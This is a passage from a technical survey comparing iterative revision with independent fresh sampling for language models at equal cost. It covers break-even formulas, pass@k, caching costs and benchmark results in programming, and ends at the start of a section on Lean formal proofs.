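where c is its cost. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, proposed this measure for comparing AI systems and proved that it picks the best use of a budget. Their proof assumes several methods that one can repeat independently. Every dollar spent on a method adds that method's ratio to the total, so no mixture can add more per dollar than the method with the highest ratio.

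Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time and costs 1 unit, while a revision costs 1.8 units because its prompt is longer. The revision breaks even when

−ln(1 − q) / 1.8 = −ln(0.8) / 1

which gives q = 1 − 0.8^1.8, or about 0.33. A revision that succeeds 30% of the time loses, although its chance of success is half as high again as that of a fresh attempt. With 9 units left after the first failure, nine fresh attempts find a solution 87% of the time, and five such revisions find one 83% of the time.

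The proof also assumes that the budget is large compared with the cost of one attempt. Otherwise, budget too small to fund another attempt can change which option is better. For example, a revision that succeeds 34% of the time has a slightly better ratio than a fresh attempt. But if only 2 units remain, two fresh attempts have a 36% chance of at least one success, while one revision has a 34% chance and leaves 0.2 units unused.

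The figure of 0.33 applies when each problem has its own spending limit. If many problems share one budget, the system can stop work on each problem once it is solved and use the remaining budget on the others. Two fresh attempts then cost 1.8 units on average, because only 80% of the problems need the second, and together they solve 36% of the problems. The revision therefore has to reach 36% to break even, and the quantity to minimise is c/s, the average cost per solved problem, which Dong and Shigida discuss as *cost of pass*. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare, because −ln(1 − s) is close to s when s is small.

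Judging one step at a time can also mislead, since a weak first revision may be worth making if it leads to a strong second one. Dong and Shigida therefore apply the same measure to whole runs. If a run of n model calls succeeds with probability P(n) and costs C(n), the best length is the n that maximizes −ln(1 − P(n)) / C(n). If a run reaches that length without success, the system should start a new one.

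For example, suppose the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time at cost 1, the first revision 35% at cost 1.8, and the second revision 20% at cost 2.6. The ratio is 0.22 for the first attempt alone, 0.23 with one revision and 0.16 with two, so the best policy is to revise once and then start again.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives the general condition for restarting. If the restart itself uses none of the budget, restarting is better exactly when a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. Restarts therefore help when an attempt's chance of success falls as it goes on, and hurt when solutions tend to come late. No restart schedule is right for every task. For example, a system that restarts after 10 steps will never succeed on a task where every successful attempt takes 12.

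### Why the remaining problems are harder

The formulas above describe a single problem, but benchmarks contain many, and the problems left after a failed attempt are harder on average than the full set. If half of the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.02, a first attempt solves 26% of them on average. It solves half of the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones, so about two thirds of the remaining problems are hard, and a second fresh attempt solves only about 18% of the remaining problems on average.

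| Failed attempts so far | Problems solved so far (%) | Success rate of the next fresh attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 |
| 2 | 39 | 12 |
| 3 | 47 | 8 |

Nothing about the model or the prompt has changed between the rows. Only the mix of problems has.

Ignoring this selection can distort the comparison in either direction. Putting the average of 26% into the formula for three fresh attempts gives 59% instead of the true 47%, which makes fresh attempts look too strong. A revision that solves 22% of the failed problems seems worse than a first attempt at 26%, but a fresh attempt solves only 18% of those same problems. If the revision costs 1.8 units, it has to solve about 28% of them to match two more fresh attempts, which cost about the same on average. Using 26% as the success rate of a fresh attempt would raise that requirement to 47% and lead to rejecting many useful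 revisions.

Selection also lowers the success rate of fresh attempts from round to round, so the falling success rates in many revision loops do not by themselves show that revision is becoming less effective.

A fair experiment takes the problems that the first attempt failed and tries both revision and fresh attempts on each one. Both methods use the same model and validator, and both stop at the first accepted answer. The fresh attempts need a temperature above zero so that they differ. The experimenter then compares how many of these problems each method has solved for each amount of compute used.

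### How far repeated sampling goes

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how success grows with the number of fresh attempts, using up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics, formal proof and programming tasks. Each tenfold increase in samples often raised the share of problems with at least one correct sample by roughly the same number of percentage points. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

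The pattern was similar on larger tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. Five attempts per problem cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. Many fresh attempts from a cheaper model may therefore be the strongest alternative to a revision loop. Brown and colleagues did not test revision, but noted that it would make each attempt more expensive and perhaps more likely to succeed.

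Pass@k can be estimated by drawing N samples for each problem, counting the C correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random choice of k samples includes at least one correct one. With two correct samples out of ten, the estimate for k = 3 is 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A study that uses it for fresh attempts but counts the successes of its revision loop directly gives revision a small unfair advantage.

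Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slow growth in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They checked that failure on each problem falls exponentially with k, in line with (1 − p)^k. The average failure rate falls much more slowly because it comes to depend on a few very hard problems, whose success rates are close to zero. They also proved that −ln(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small. Late gains from fresh attempts thus depend on how many nearly impossible problems the benchmark contains. So do late gains from revision, unless the diagnostics make those problems easier.

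#### The value of a checker

Every fresh attempt helps only if something can pick out the correct one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, calculated how many samples this takes with and without a checker. Let Δ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer minus the probability of its most common wrong answer. If a system returns the most common answer, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after

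2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

samples. With a checker that scores the correct answer highest, 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ samples are enough. They also proved that in the worst case the number of samples really does have to grow as 1/Δ² without a checker and as 1/Δ with one.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, so Δ = 0.1. By the formulas, 600 samples are enough for 95% reliability with a vote, and 60 are enough with a checker. Both numbers are higher than necessary. With a perfect checker, the correct answer only has to appear once, and nine samples give a 96% chance of that. A vote would need roughly 130 samples.

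The theorem assumes that the correct answer is also the most common one. When it is not, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to win, while a checker can still pick out a correct one. Brown and colleagues saw something close to this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer without a checker rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

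If fresh attempts have to settle on an answer by vote, a revision loop may beat them only because it has a validator. Voting was fair in Mirzaei's study of self-criticism because none of the methods had an outside check.

Huang, Li and colleagues also proved that revision can raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next, which fresh sampling cannot do because every attempt draws from the same distribution. They constructed a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that contains several methods and uses a checker's scores to learn during the conversation which one suits the task. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one, and it doesn't account for the compute used by the extra rounds.

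### What counts as cost

The choice of cost measure can decide which method wins.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Method it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The length of prompts and answers | Revision |
| Output tokens | The growing prompt | Revision |
| All tokens, counted equally | Price differences between kinds of token | Fresh attempts |
| Money | Waiting time | Depends on the price list |
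| Elapsed time | The total amount of computation | Fresh attempts |

Hariri and colleagues ask researchers to state the unit of the budget and report separately any resources that have no common unit, such as samples and calls to an evaluator. Many studies of revision limit only the number of attempts. *DENSE* (2026), which gives agents feedback on their earlier runs, states that the equal numbers of attempts in its protocol do not mean equal tokens or money.

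#### Growing prompts

When a loop keeps its full history, every round has to read all the earlier ones again. Suppose the task takes x tokens, and each failed attempt takes m tokens together with its diagnostic. Over T attempts the model reads

T × x + m × T(T − 1)/2

input tokens, so the input grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) and *The Harness Effect* (2026) derive the same growth for agents that call a model many times in one conversation.

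Prompt caching reduces the price of this repetition. A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and the provider can reuse them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price on first use with the standard cache, and between 0.025 and 0.1 times the normal price on each later use, depending on the model. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to write to the cache with its newer models, and 0.05 or 0.1 times to read from it.

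The table below shows costs at Anthropic's late-2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a 1,000-token task with 800-token answers and 200-token diagnostics, when all ten attempts run.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh attempts | 10,000 | 8,000 | $0.100 | $0.083 |
| One attempt and nine revisions | 55,000 | 8,000 | $0.190 | $0.110 |

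Revision costs 90% more than fresh attempts without caching and about 30% more with it. If a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a revision that costs 1.3 times as much breaks even at a success rate of 25%, compared with 33% when it costs 1.8 times as much. If each attempt also produces 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and the loop leaves these out of later prompts, revision costs only about 3% more and breaks even at about 21%. For reasoning models, the longer prompt therefore often adds little to the cost, and the comparison depends mainly on whether seeing the failure raises the chance of success.

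Caching shrinks the squared term but does not remove it, so long runs still become expensive. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* estimates that caching cuts the coefficient of T² from 0.5 to 0.05. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that reading cached text made up 13% to 30% of the cost of short agent runs and 53% to 73% of the cost of long ones. Cost grew roughly with the square of the number of tool calls.

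*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs and found that a cache could serve 98.6% of their input tokens. Charging full price for every input token would overstate the cost about sevenfold. The number of calls explained 84% of the variation in log cost between runs, while the average length of tool outputs explained only 4%. Shortening diagnostics therefore saves little in such runs compared with making fewer calls, although Kumar and Pandey did not test whether agents can still succeed with fewer calls.

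Some loops lose the discount. The cache works only up to the first token that differs, so if a script deletes or summarises old attempts, everything after the change is billed at the higher price again. Cache entries also expire. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so after a ten-minute test suite, the whole prompt is billed at the higher price again.

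#### Elapsed time

Running fresh attempts in parallel takes much less time than revising in a chain. If an attempt takes two minutes and a check takes one, ten fresh attempts can finish in three minutes, but a chain of ten attempts takes half an hour. Sampling many answers from one prompt also uses hardware efficiently, since the computer can process the prompt once and generate the answers in batches.

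Running all the attempts in parallel costs more because some of them may turn out to be unnecessary. With p = 0.2, ten parallel attempts always cost 10 units. Running up to ten attempts in sequence and stopping at the first success costs about 4.5 units on average, with the same 89% chance of solving the problem. Parallel requests can also miss the cache discount, since Anthropic's cache entry becomes available only after the first response begins. Researchers making an equal-cost comparison should therefore report whether the fresh attempts ran in parallel or in sequence.

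### A test on Codeforces problems

Dong and Shigida tested these ideas on 216 problems from the three main difficulty divisions of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. All the problems were newer than the models, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each method had a budget of up to $2 per problem, and a separate comparison allowed up to 50 calls to the model. The site's judge decided whether a program was correct.

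The first method made fresh attempts, each a single call that returned a complete program. The second ran SWE-agent, an open-source system that gives a model a terminal where it can write, run and debug code. The agent could submit a program, see the judge's verdict and continue. The third split the budget equally among three separate copies of SWE-agent.

Fresh attempts solved more problems than either agent method at every level of spending and in all three divisions, with OpenAI's o3 and with the other models tested. The result was the same when Dong and Shigida compared the methods by number of calls instead of dollars. Prompt caching was on throughout, so the agents' long prompts cannot explain the whole gap, and each agent call was also less productive.

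Dong and Shigida ran Claude Sonnet 4 many times on one of the easier problems, which a single call solved just under 30% of the time. The agent's cost grew almost with the square of its number of calls, even with caching. An agent run that costs four times as much as a single call would have to succeed about 76% of the time to match four fresh attempts. The agent's success rate was well below that of fresh attempts at equal cost. The trend was similar on a much harder problem, though the estimates were less precise.

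They also had another model, GPT-4.1, classify the agents' weaknesses in failed runs. The most frequent, at 19.3%, was choosing an algorithm too slow for the problem. Another 7.4% involved repeatedly making small changes to the same idea without progress, and 7.0% involved poor debugging. The largest category fits the planning and graph-colouring results on diagnostics, since a "time limit exceeded" verdict shows that a program is too slow but gives no hint of a faster algorithm.

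The experiment does not show that feedback from tests is useless, because Dong and Shigida did not test a plain loop that returns the failed program and its failing test. They tested only one agent system, SWE-agent, a general tool for working in large codebases that uses some of its calls to handle files a single-call answer never touches. Their models date from 2025, and they expect agents to do better on work that requires exploring files.

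Fresh attempts are not always better on self-contained problems either. On 40 ALE-Bench problems in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), revising programs with feedback from public test cases scored 116 to 158 points higher than taking the best of many fresh programs with the same number of tokens. ALE-Bench scores programs on the quality of their solutions instead of only passing or failing them, so a revision can build on a program that already earns some points. The break-even rule does not cover such tasks because it counts partial success as failure.

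## Equal-cost results in programming

Most equal-cost comparisons of revision with fresh attempts concern programming, because running a test suite on thousands of programs costs very little. Olausson, Inala and colleagues set the standard for later studies with *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023; published at ICLR 2024). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on Python problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short functions, and on 300 problems sampled from APPS, a harder set that ranges from introductory exercises to competition questions.

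### Repair trees and matched sample counts

Olausson and colleagues organized the attempts into a *repair tree*. The model first writes several programs independently. If they all fail the tests, the model receives each failed program with its error message, explains the fault in a few sentences and writes a repaired version. It can repair the same program several times, starting each time from the original failed version. A tree with ten starting programs and one repair of each contains 20 programs, so the fair comparison is with 20 independent attempts.

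For GPT-4 on APPS, that tree had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh attempts. A tree with two starting programs and ten repairs of each contains 22 programs, and its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. The budgets are almost the same, so the difference comes from how they were divided between starting programs and repairs. For every model, adding starting programs raised the tree's success rate relative to fresh attempts, while adding repairs of the same program was rarely worth the extra compute. Olausson and colleagues explain that with more starting programs, at least one is more likely to be close to correct.

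Even the best trees improved little on fresh attempts. The largest gains were 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, where it already solved nearly everything. These gains are relative, so an 8% gain means solving 54 problems instead of 50. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of starting programs.

Counting programs leaves out the tokens in the written explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting all the tokens the model generated, and the trends stayed the same. Neither count includes the tokens the model reads, which for a repair include the failed program and its error message, so a 5% lead might disappear if those were counted too.

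They also tested whether poor explanations were limiting the repair loop. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained a weaker model's mistakes, the weaker model did better at every budget than it did by explaining its own mistakes or by making fresh attempts. But the comparison did not count the stronger model's higher price, and a user who can afford GPT-4's explanations could also have GPT-4 write the programs.

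People explained failures in GPT-4's code better than GPT-4 did. Sixteen participants wrote explanations for 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two per program, and GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. People also suggested a different overall approach more often. The error messages were the same in both conditions, so GPT-4 was limited by how it interpreted them.

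### Dividing a fixed number of programs

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, tested larger budgets on competition problems, mainly from CodeContests. They let the model write k programs, and a script submitted the n that did best on the few public tests in the problem statement. They then used separate hidden tests to check whether any submission was correct. Every program in a revision chain, including failed ones, counted towards k.

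When Zheng and colleagues ran ten chains with Llama 3.1 70B without limiting the number of programs, longer chains always scored higher. But with a limit of 100 programs and ten submissions, chains of more than three attempts did worse than a larger number of short chains.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with three programs and one submission.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
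|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Fresh attempts with a reasoning prompt | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Revision with test results | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Revision with test results and reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Plain revision scored 4.5 points lower than fresh attempts with GPT-4o, but 2.2 and 2.5 points higher with the Llama models. These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which puts fresh attempts at a disadvantage by making them similar to one another. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.1% of problems with either method.

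Asking the models to reason before rewriting a failed program made revision the best method for all three, but much of that gain may come from the reasoning. With 30 programs and ten submissions at temperature 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B solved 42.3% of the problems with plain fresh attempts, 47.8% with fresh attempts that included a reasoning prompt, and 48.4% with both reasoning and revision. Today's reasoning models reason before answering without being prompted, so a modern comparison of fresh attempts with revision should look more like 47.8% against 48.4%.

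Zheng and colleagues also found that more detailed feedback made each new program more similar to the last. Most models did best with simple feedback (the verdict alone or the failing tests) and gained nothing from a debugger's record of intermediate values. They acknowledge that measuring compute by the number of programs favours revision, because it ignores the extra text in a revision prompt.

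Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, concluded that having varied candidates matters more than improving each one. They drew up to 50 programs per problem from open models and had the models debug each program for up to three rounds. The first round of debugging raised the share of problems with at least one correct program, and later rounds added little. The debugged sets used more model calls than the sets without debugging, so this part of the study does not compare methods at an equal number of calls.

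In their tests with CodeLlama-7B, fresh attempts covered the most problems at temperatures between 1.6 and 1.8 on two sets of basic problems and between 1.2 and 1.4 on competition problems. This matters for every comparison in this section because many studies sample at 0.7 or 0.8, which may understate how well fresh attempts can do.

A system can also combine breadth and depth. In *S\**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 programs and revise each for up to two rounds using the public tests. The model then wrote inputs on which pairs of candidates gave different outputs, and used the results to choose between them. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, this raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved from 47.4% to 70.1%. Choosing the most common behaviour among 16 fresh programs gave 55.9%, and revising one program twice gave 59.5%.

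The combined system could write 48 programs before choosing among them, compared with 16 for the vote and three for the single chain. The vote also did not use the public tests. GPT-4o mini did the revising for the reasoning models, which may explain why one of them, QwQ-32B, fell from 62.1% to 59.3% after debugging. The study shows that the whole system works, but not how much of the gain comes from revision.

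### Newer models on short programs

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to five attempts per problem on HumanEval and on 257 problems from MBPP, and saw its previous program and the error message before each revision. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two revisions produced 76% to 95% of the total gain.

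The kind of error strongly affected the chance of a repair. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. Wrong results were the most common failure in every model. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty word, while a wrong result shows only that something in the logic is wrong.

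Arimbur then compared revision with five fresh samples on HumanEval for four of the models.

| Model | Solved by revision (%) | Solved by fresh samples (%) | Tokens, revision | Tokens, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

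Arimbur concludes that revision always uses fewer tokens than fresh sampling and becomes more attractive as models improve. The token counts do not support the first claim, because revision stopped at the first program that passed, while fresh sampling always drew all five programs, even when the first was correct.

The published figures allow a rough correction for Llama 3.3 70B. Its 820 fresh samples used about 280 tokens each. At that rate, the 164 first attempts in the revision run used about 46,000 of its 112,000 tokens, which leaves about 900 for each of the 72 revisions, more than three times as many as a fresh attempt. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used about 70,000 to 80,000 tokens, fewer than the 112,000 used with revision. The tokens used for revisions would have been enough for about eight more fresh attempts at each of the 28 problems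 that the first attempt failed, but the comparison allowed only four.

The 2.4-point lead for Llama 3.3 70B is also within the noise. After two revisions with the same prompt, that model had solved 90.9% of the problems in one of Arimbur's runs and 87.8% in another. The methods also differed in temperature, with revisions run at zero and fresh samples at 0.8. The pattern across models is plausible, but the study does not show that revision does better at equal cost.

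In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller reasoning models solved more LiveCodeBench problems with fresh attempts than with the same number of attempts in a chain, even when the chain included error messages from running the code. With Gemini, the advantage was largest on hard problems.

The best scores from revision loops with 2026 models come without an equal-cost comparison. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) tests models on writing trading programs and gives them feedback over up to ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.8% of the tasks on its first attempt, 95.2% within three and 97.5% within five. GPT-5.4 solved 70.2% on its first attempt and 91.5% within three.

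Two revisions fixed about 80% of Opus's failures, raising its solve rate from 75.8% to 95.2%, but three fresh attempts might have done as well. If every task were equally hard, three attempts with a 75.8% chance each would solve 98.6%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the actual figure would be lower, and it could be above or below 95.2%. The benchmark's multi-turn results don't include fresh attempts, and none of the studies in this section compares the two methods on the strongest models of late 2026.

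### What one round of revision repairs and spoils

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (August 2026) gave seven models a single round of revision on three Python benchmarks. It compared Self-Debug and Self-Refine, starting both from the same program for each task so that neither gained from a luckier first attempt. Self-Debug, which uses the results of running the code, raised the score in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own criticism, lowered the score in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four.

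The study accounts for cost. Self-Refine used more extra tokens than Self-Debug and got worse results, and how cost-effective Self-Debug was depended on each model's prices. But the study measured gains against the unrevised program, so it doesn't show whether spending the same amount on a second fresh attempt would have improved results as much.

SELF-POT, a benchmark from October 2026, charges every model call in dollars, including the calls that criticise answers or choose between them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use the formula that Zhang applied to self-correction, gain = (1 − p) × r − p × d, where p is the share of first answers that are correct, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Revision helps exactly when p is below r / (r + d). If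 it repairs half of the wrong programs and breaks 1% of the correct ones, it helps only when fewer than about 98% of the first programs are correct.

This explains the difference between the two one-round methods. A loop that revises only programs that fail a correct test has d = 0, so it cannot end below its starting score. It can still score lower than fresh attempts, which the identity does not account for.

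SELF-POT only partly tests iterative revision with solver and validator feedback. Its revision method is one round of self-critique, in which the model reviews its program and either approves or rewrites it. In the single-attempt baseline, the model may run its program on the public examples before submitting it, so the baseline can already include a short loop with outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of 100 competition problems that each model solved.

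| Model | One attempt | Two attempts, chosen by public examples | Three attempts, chosen by the model | Self-critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 97 | 69 | not run |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 91 | 81 | not run |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 81 | 55 | not run |

Revision ran on only two models, because the others could not fit a full-length critique and the answer into their prompts. Neither model solved more problems with revision. DeepSeek lost one problem when its critique ran out of room and the system submitted an empty program. For Qwen3-Next, a single attempt cost 1.9 cents, revision cost 2.5 cents and two fresh attempts cost 3.8 cents. Only the two fresh attempts solved more problems than the single attempt.

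Three attempts did worse than two because of how the system chose between them. Across the five models, at least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, but only 376 submissions were correct when a model acted as judge. The judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first non-empty program in those cases raised the total to 437. Replacing the judge with a rule that chose the program passing the most public examples raised it to 453 and cut the cost by 12% to 49%.

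Yang and colleagues made these choices afterwards, from saved programs, so the 453 does not come from a new trial. The result still shows that a few example tests are enough to find almost every correct program in a small set. If public tests are available but a study has a model choose among fresh attempts instead, revision will look better than it is.

Changing the model can matter more than either method. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 problems with one attempt per problem, costing 1.3 cents each. GLM-5 solved only 81 at 21 cents per problem, even after a second attempt added 15 points.

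### Repository-level tasks

An agent that repairs a real code base already revises during a single run, since it edits files, runs tests and reads the results. For such an agent, the choice is between continuing one run and starting another.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested longer runs and repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, using a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task. They first raised the limit on a run from 25 turns to 150, where a turn is one action and the reply to it. The share of bugs fixed levelled off beyond 125 turns and reached 61.4% at 150. They then made eight separate runs per bug and had another trained model predict how each patch would do on the tests. Submitting the patch with the best prediction fixed 70.8% of the bugs.

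Eight runs use roughly eight times the compute of one, so the two curves do not show that breadth is the better use of compute. They do show that a single run stops benefiting from extra turns while the model could still fix some of the remaining bugs. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 76.2% of the bugs, which means that seven more runs fixed about 38% of the bugs that one run missed. Choosing a patch by prediction instead of running the real tests lowered the success rate from 76.2% to 70.8%.

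Using fewer parallel runs gives smaller gains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two open models, found that three parallel runs per task, with the model checking the results, added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a version with several programming languages.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared two methods with equal token budgets. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one million tokens per try on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works through a command line. One method spent the tokens on three fresh runs. The other made one run, saved copies of the whole machine along the way, and started up to two new agents from promising copies. Across five tasks with five tries each, the first method succeeded in 17 of 25 tries and the second in 6 of 25.

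Graviet works at Daytona, whose software makes the saved copies, so the result goes against the company's interest. Graviet and Shah identify several reasons for the result. The first run and its successors had to share the budget, so some ran out before finishing. The successors tended to keep editing around a wrong decision they found in the files. They also had to relearn how the project worked, and one used about 190,000 tokens where a successful fresh run needed about 90,000. The system also chose which copies to continue from by signs of activity, such as edited files, which are weak evidence of progress.

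Continuing earlier work did better than starting over when that work was hard to recreate. Graviet and Shah built a task whose solution depended on a database outside the project's files. Agents that started from a full copy of the machine solved it in four of five tries, and agents that started from scratch or from the saved code changes never did. On the original tasks, the new agents received the files without any account of what had gone wrong, so the experiment tests the value of unfinished work more than the value of feedback.

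*SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses earlier work more selectively, starting some new runs from steps in earlier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed more bugs than repeated fresh runs and cost up to 17.4% less, the best case across several models and agent programs. On SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench, it fixed up to 22.6% more bugs and cost up to 9.0% less, but these tests used only one model, Devstral-Small-2, in one agent program. The results show that continuing from earlier work can be better than starting over on large code bases if the system picks the right place to continue.

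Choosing when to give up on an attempt is just as hard. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting a failing agent at a well-chosen step with only the remaining budget raised the estimated success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the rate by 0.07, and restarting where a judge model located the mistake also lowered it. The 0.57 estimate assumes the system never interrupts a run that was about to succeed, which a real system cannot guarantee.

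### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the comparisons that gave both methods the same budget, with the measure each one used.

| Study | Task | Equal budget in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | APPS, GPT-4 | Programs | Revision ahead by 5% with many starts, behind by 3% with few |
| Zheng and colleagues | CodeContests | Programs | Plain revision behind for GPT-4o, ahead for two Llama models |
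| Arimbur | HumanEval | Maximum attempts | Revision behind for the smallest of four models, level or ahead for the rest |
| *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* | LiveCodeBench | Programs | Fresh attempts ahead |
| Dong and Shigida | Codeforces | Dollars, and separately model calls | Fresh attempts ahead of agents |
| Graviet and Shah | Terminal tasks | Tokens | Fresh runs ahead |

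The studies disagree partly because they measure budgets differently. In the table, revision wins only in studies that count programs or attempts, and a revision costs more than a fresh attempt. In the Llama 3.3 70B run, it cost about three times as much, mostly because the answers were short and the failed program and error message made up much of the prompt. Counting attempts is less misleading for reasoning models, because their long reasoning accounts for more of the cost than the extra prompt does. The choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement, since fresh attempts also won on LiveCodeBench when the number of programs was equal.

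Whether revision helps more than a fresh attempt depends partly on the type of mistake. A fresh attempt will probably avoid an accidental mistake, but not one caused by information missing from the prompt, because every fresh attempt lacks the same information. Arimbur's small test on LiveCodeBench may contain an example. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 problems on its first attempt, partly because they required a particular way of reading input and printing output, and it solved eight after seeing the errors. Fresh attempts could easily have failed in the same way each time. Many attempts at competition problems fail because the algorithm is wrong or too slow, and an error message then gives little indication of what to try instead. This is consistent with the poor results for revision on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

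Stronger models usually read errors better, which helps revision, but they also write more correct programs from scratch. Olausson and colleagues found that the success rates of revision and fresh attempts rise and fall together, and that this makes it hard to predict which method will do better on a given task. Small models tend to use errors poorly. Fresh attempts beat revision for Llama 3.1 8B, and Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found the same for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Results for larger models are mixed. On the same problems, plain revision did better than fresh attempts for Llama 3.1 405B but worse for GPT-4o. Revision did better for GPT-4o too once the prompt asked it to reason about the failure first.

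Much of the remaining difference between results comes from the strength of the baseline. Fresh attempts do better when they are sampled at a higher temperature, selected using public tests, and allowed to stop at the first success, but few studies do all three. Revision does better when it starts from several different programs and repairs each one once or twice. Even with the same model and tests, a study will therefore favour fresh attempts if it compares well-run ones with a long revision chain, and revision if it compares a broad repair tree with five low-temperature samples.

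## Equal-cost results in formal proof

Formal proof is a cleaner test of revision than programming because a proof checker examines every step, while a test suite covers only the inputs someone included. Most of the research uses Lean, which has a large library of proved theorems called Mathlib. A Lean proof is usually a list of *tactics*, commands that each change the goal until nothing remains to prove. The kernel, a small core program, then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic.

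```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rw [Nat.zero_add]
```

The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using a known fact. `Nat.zero_add` is the fact that 0 + n = n. The goal contains nothing of the form 0 + n, so Lean rejects the step and prints the pattern it could not find. Replacing `Nat.zero_add` with `Nat.add_zero`, the fact that n + 0 = n, completes the proof.

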